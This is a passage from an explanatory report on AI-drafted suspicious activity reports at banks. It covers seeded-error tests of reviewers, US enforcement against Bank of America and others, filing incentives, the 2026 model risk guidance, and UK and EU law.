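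A bank can also use the catch rate with the edit count to estimate how many errors got through. If investigators corrected 110 real errors during the same quarter, a 55% catch rate implies that the drafts contained about 200 and that 90 got through. With the interval of 40% to 70%, the number that got through could be from about 47 to 165. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones.

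The bank can repeat the test after changing the review, but with only 40 errors in each test it can detect only a large improvement. The catch rate would have to rise from 55% by roughly 22 percentage points before the bank could be reasonably confident that the rise wasn't due to chance. With 160 errors in each test, a rise of about 11 points would be enough. Those 160 errors must differ from one another, because if the bank shows the same error to four investigators, it learns more about the investigators than about how well the review catches other errors.

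## What supervisors require and what banks are penalised for

American law requires banks to report suspicious activity but leaves most of the method to them. It doesn't require a bank to run a seeded-error test, or even to have someone read a drafted narrative before filing it. Supervisors penalise banks mainly for late or missing reports, which gives a reviewer more reason to approve a doubtful draft than to stop it.

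### Who answers for a wrong or missing report

The bank is responsible for reporting suspicious activity, regardless of who or what wrote the narrative. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, lists the Bank Secrecy Act's other requirements. A bank must have internal controls, train its staff, test its compliance independently, keep monitoring its customers' activity, and designate one or more people to run compliance from day to day. Neither these rules nor the reporting regulation requires those people to read each narrative.

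A bank that filed unread drafts would still be taking a serious risk. FinCEN can penalise banks and individuals for wilful violations, and in civil cases it need only show reckless disregard or wilful blindness. It doesn't have to prove that anyone knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive. The statute caps the penalty for one wilful violation at the greater of $25,000 or the amount of the transaction up to $100,000, before adjustment for inflation. The cap for one negligent violation is $500, with up to $50,000 more for a pattern of negligence. Penalties can become very large because FinCEN may count each day without an adequate compliance programme as a separate violation.

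An investigator who overlooks one wrong digit in an account number is hardly reckless, but a bank would be in a much weaker position if it knew its reviewers missed most errors and did nothing about it. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), Bank of America's own validation reports repeatedly showed that its alert scoring was badly calibrated. In 2023 its global head of financial crimes had a senior manager repeat an unfavourable test, and the second version concluded that the system was "working as intended".

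A compliance department might therefore hesitate to run a seeded-error test, because a catch rate of 33% would be evidence that the bank knew about the problem. But avoiding the test for that reason could itself look like wilful blindness, so the bank is best protected if it runs the test and acts on the result.

### What the legal protection for filers covers

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents are not liable to any person for reporting a possible violation of law, or for failing to tell the customer about the report. This doesn't stop the government from bringing its own case, so FinCEN can still penalise a bank for an inaccurate report even though the customer can't sue over it.

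Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the court covering New York found no such requirement in the statute. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the court covering Florida held that the bank must suspect in good faith that somebody may have broken the law.

This disagreement could matter if nobody reads the draft. Suppose the restaurant owner learned that a report had accused him of refusing to explain his cash. In Florida he could argue that nobody at the bank had suspected him, because software wrote the accusation and the bank filed it automatically. It is hard to predict what a court would decide, because neither case involved software, and the confidentiality rules would make it very difficult for him to get that far. But the bank could answer his argument more easily if an investigator had read the file and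 recorded an honest suspicion.

### The classifier and the drafter under the 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement about applying it to anti-money-laundering systems. The new text covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, including ones they buy, but excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

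The guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. It still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank that drafts narratives with a chain of programs will therefore find that the guidance covers only some of those programs.

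| Part of the process | Does the guidance cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that flags cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 | Probably not | It is a fixed rule |
| The classifier that gives the florist a probability of 0.72 | Yes | It produces a statistical estimate |
| An agent that gathers the case file | No | It is agentic AI |
| A template that inserts dates and amounts | Probably not | It follows fixed rules |
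| A language model that writes the narrative | No | It is generative AI |
| Code that adds up the deposits in a draft | No | It does simple arithmetic |

A bank that followed the guidance would compare the classifier's predictions with what investigators later found, and so learn how many innocent customers the classifier flags. The guidance doesn't include an equivalent test of the drafts, such as how often they omit an important wire transfer. Testing the classifier alone wouldn't show that the draft leaves out the florist's 0.72.

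The importance of this gap is easy to exaggerate. Even for the classifier, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They also expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A drafting tool outside the guidance is still part of how the bank reports suspicious activity, so the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements for internal controls and independent testing apply to it. But there is no common account of how to test a drafting tool, so each bank and its examiners have to work one out.

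In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but they do not appear to have done so yet. FinCEN also proposed an overhaul of its anti-money-laundering programme rules that month. According to Compliance Week, the proposal would end risk-assessment requirements from 2024. Banks must follow the existing programme rules unless a final version takes effect.

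### Why a reviewer has little reason to stop a draft

Several recent American penalties concern suspicious activity that institutions reported late, inaccurately or not at all. The table draws on accounts from Legal 500, Compliance Week, Miller & Chevalier and *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M in October* (2026).

| Institution | Authority | Penalty | Reporting failure |
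|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | FinCEN | $1.2 billion | Failed to file timely and accurate reports |
| American Express National Bank | OCC | $350 million | Filed reports late |
| UBS Financial Services | FinCEN | $125 million | Failed to file timely and accurate reports on hundreds of suspicious transactions |
| Merrill Lynch | SEC | $7.5 million | Failed to file numerous reports between April 2020 and September 2024 |

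The three largest penalties also covered other failings, such as weak checks on customers, so they don't show how much a bank would be penalised for a bad report alone. Two of them did cite accuracy, so a bank can't safely ignore it. None of the four institutions was penalised for sending an unnecessary report.

Suppose, using invented figures, that when a bank drops a case it should have reported, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the mistake will later cost it $100,000. Each such mistake then costs $1,000 on average. If writing and filing a report costs $200, filing is cheaper than dropping the case whenever the chance that the activity deserves a report is above 20%. If software cuts the cost of a report to $50, that threshold falls to 5%.

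| Situation | Cost of filing | Extra cost of a needless report | Filing is cheaper when the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write the narrative | $200 | None | 20% |
| Software drafts it | $50 | None | 5% |
| Software drafts it, and needless reports have a price | $50 | $500 | 37% |

Suppose filing a report costs a bank *c*, a needless report costs it a further *k*, and the authorities have a chance *q* of discovering a wrongly dropped case, which then costs the bank *L*. Filing is worthwhile when the chance that a case warrants a report exceeds (*c* + *k*) / (*qL* + *k*). Cheaper drafting lowers *c*, which makes weaker cases worth filing.

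Suppose the florist's reviewer finds the deposits from last February and now thinks there is only a 10% chance that the case deserves a report. If she weighed only the work of writing a narrative against the risk of being penalised for a missing report, she would drop the case if she had to write the narrative herself and file it if the software had already written one. A conscientious reviewer would instead apply the legal test, which gives her no reason to report a transaction just because the draft is ready. But the ready draft still gives her an incentive to file, much as it does the bank, because she will probably never hear about a needless report again, whereas an examiner may ask her about a missing one.

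American supervisors have tried to reduce this pressure. If a bank followed a sound process, examiners shouldn't criticise it for not filing a report unless the failure was significant or involved bad faith. The October 2025 answers also made dropping a case less work. Investigators who file only for fear of an examiner's criticism may therefore be more cautious than the rules require, but a bank can't be sure in advance which missed reports an examiner will consider significant.

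A needless report can also lead to trouble indirectly if it contributes to a bank's decision to close a customer's account. US prosecutors have reportedly subpoenaed banks for the names of people whose accounts they closed and the reasons, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). This gives banks some reason to correct a false accusation, but the investigations concern account closures, not the reports.

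AUSTRAC's warnings to Australian banks in late 2025 are a partial test of whether supervisors tolerate needless reports. Katie Miller suggested that banks might be filing large numbers of reports simply to avoid penalties, as the cost argument would predict. The Decoder also reports that banks had turned to language models over the previous two years to cut costs. Miller complained that the resulting reports could be full of data but have little intelligence value.

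Some of her remarks point the other way. She said that banks were leaning towards fewer reports of higher quality, and that AUSTRAC would need to assess whether banks were using AI just to increase volume. The private reprimand of one major bank, which The Decoder attributes to industry sources, suggests that banks can be penalised for poor reports. But a reprimand is minor beside the A$1.3 billion that Westpac agreed to pay in 2020, largely for failing to report millions of international transfers properly. Those reports were routine and involved no judgement about suspicion, but a bank's compliance staff would still learn from the case that missing reports are expensive.

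### Bank of America's uninvestigated alerts

The action against Bank of America concerned alerts and rule-based automation, not drafted narratives, but it shows how many cases a bank can lose before any reviewer sees a draft. On 13 October 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America* put the penalties at more than $1.21 billion. FinCEN's penalty was $1.2 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* explains that the OCC's $750 million counts towards it. The remaining $11.7 million settled a separate case with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American sanctions.

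The bank's monitoring system, Event Processor, assigned points to alerts and grouped the alerts by customer. It generally opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Legal 500 reports that the bank first set this threshold by "stakeholder judgment" and kept it until December 2023. Some high-risk factors earned only one point. If each of the restaurant owner's 14 deposits and two wires had raised a one-point alert, he would have had 16 points, and an investigator would probably not have reviewed his activity.

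When the bank tested groups that scored just below its threshold of 20, between 38% and 45% led to a SAR. The average was 42% in the Bank Policy Institute's survey of cases that banks did investigate, so the threshold was screening out customers about as suspicious as those in the survey. After the bank lowered the threshold, a review of past activity found nearly 8,900 missed reports involving almost $4 billion.

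Even activity above the threshold didn't always reach an investigator. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, cite the OCC's finding that from 2019 to 2023 the bank never escalated 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity its system captured. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), from their law firm, gives the same range as the share of potentially suspicious activity for which the bank filed no report. The two measures differ because many escalated cases also end without a report. The first description fits better with *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), which summarises the OCC's findings and says the bank knew for years that it was failing to escalate activity to investigators.

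In 2024 the bank also had a backlog of 200,000 alerts with no assigned investigator. Software could quickly draft a narrative for each alert, but people would still have to review the drafts. That would take about 33,000 hours at 10 minutes per draft, or 250,000 hours at the 75 minutes that a full check took in the earlier invented case. The longer review would occupy roughly 150 people for a year, so a bank under pressure to clear the backlog would have a strong reason to choose the shorter one.

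Bank of America's conduct complicates the claim that fear of penalties makes banks report too much. Its managers discussed a 2021 recalibration as a "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of SARs. They later projected that lower thresholds would double the number of investigations and require about 750 more staff. The bank saved money by not investigating, but once a reviewer has a finished draft, filing it is the easier choice. A bank may therefore investigate too few alerts and still file too many reports on those it investigates.

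Cheaper investigations could reduce this problem. If software gathered most of the records, a bank would have less reason to keep its threshold high and might find some cases like those Bank of America missed. This is probably the best argument for automation here, provided the bank spends some of the savings on review.

The closest parallel to drafting software is in the sanctions settlement, which involved a program that reused people's decisions. Sanctions screening compares payments and customers with official lists of blocked people and companies, and is separate from monitoring for suspicious activity. Bank of America automatically released any alert that exactly matched one an analyst had cleared as a false positive. An analyst's mistake could let later payments through without anyone looking at them.

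According to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), the bank processed 403 transactions worth $14.3 million through 35 blocked banks. The three main causes were a rule that reused earlier clearances, analysts approving payments by mistake, and payments going through before the bank had updated its screening list. The summary doesn't break down the transactions by cause, so the number due to reused clearances is unknown.

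The Co-Investigator AI and OCBC systems draw on past decisions, so careless approvals can also affect later cases there, though less directly than through a rule that releases a payment. A bank could limit the damage by rechecking a sample of past approvals before its software learns from them.

FinCEN's order requires Bank of America to hire a consultant to assess whether its use of technology is effective, and says the bank should maintain appropriate oversight of that technology. Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all. They argue that if readable rules could fail for nearly seven years, tools with less transparent reasoning carry even greater risks. That seems reasonable for a classifier or a language model, but hard-to-understand rules weren't Bank of America's main problem, since its own tests had shown that the rules were missing suspicious customers.

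### Britain and the European Union

British law places more responsibility on individuals. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank employees who suspect money laundering must tell the bank's nominated officer. If there are reasonable grounds for suspicion and the officer fails to pass the report on to the National Crime Agency, the officer commits a crime and can go to prison for up to five years. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. This low standard and the risk of prison give officers a strong reason to file.

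The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 come close to requiring human review. The nominated officer must be an individual, and must consider each internal report in light of the relevant information available to the bank before deciding whether there are grounds for suspicion. This suggests the officer shouldn't rely on a machine draft if the branch notes contradict it. But the regulations don't require the officer to check the wording of a narrative. The duty also begins only when a report reaches the officer, so it doesn't cover alerts that an agent like Starling's wrongly closes.

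The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, most of which it identifies by their use. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The entries on law enforcement cover systems used by the authorities or on their behalf. A bank that drafts a report is carrying out its own legal duty, so its software probably falls outside those entries. The Act's preamble also says that financial intelligence units' administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law should not count as high-risk law enforcement, and it would be odd to treat a bank's draft more strictly than the work of the agency that receives it.

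The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks to use AI but requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, or change how closely the bank checks that customer. The decision to file a suspicious-transaction report is not on this list. Customers will be able to ask for an explanation of the listed decisions and challenge them, but that right doesn't extend to a report about their own suspected crimes.
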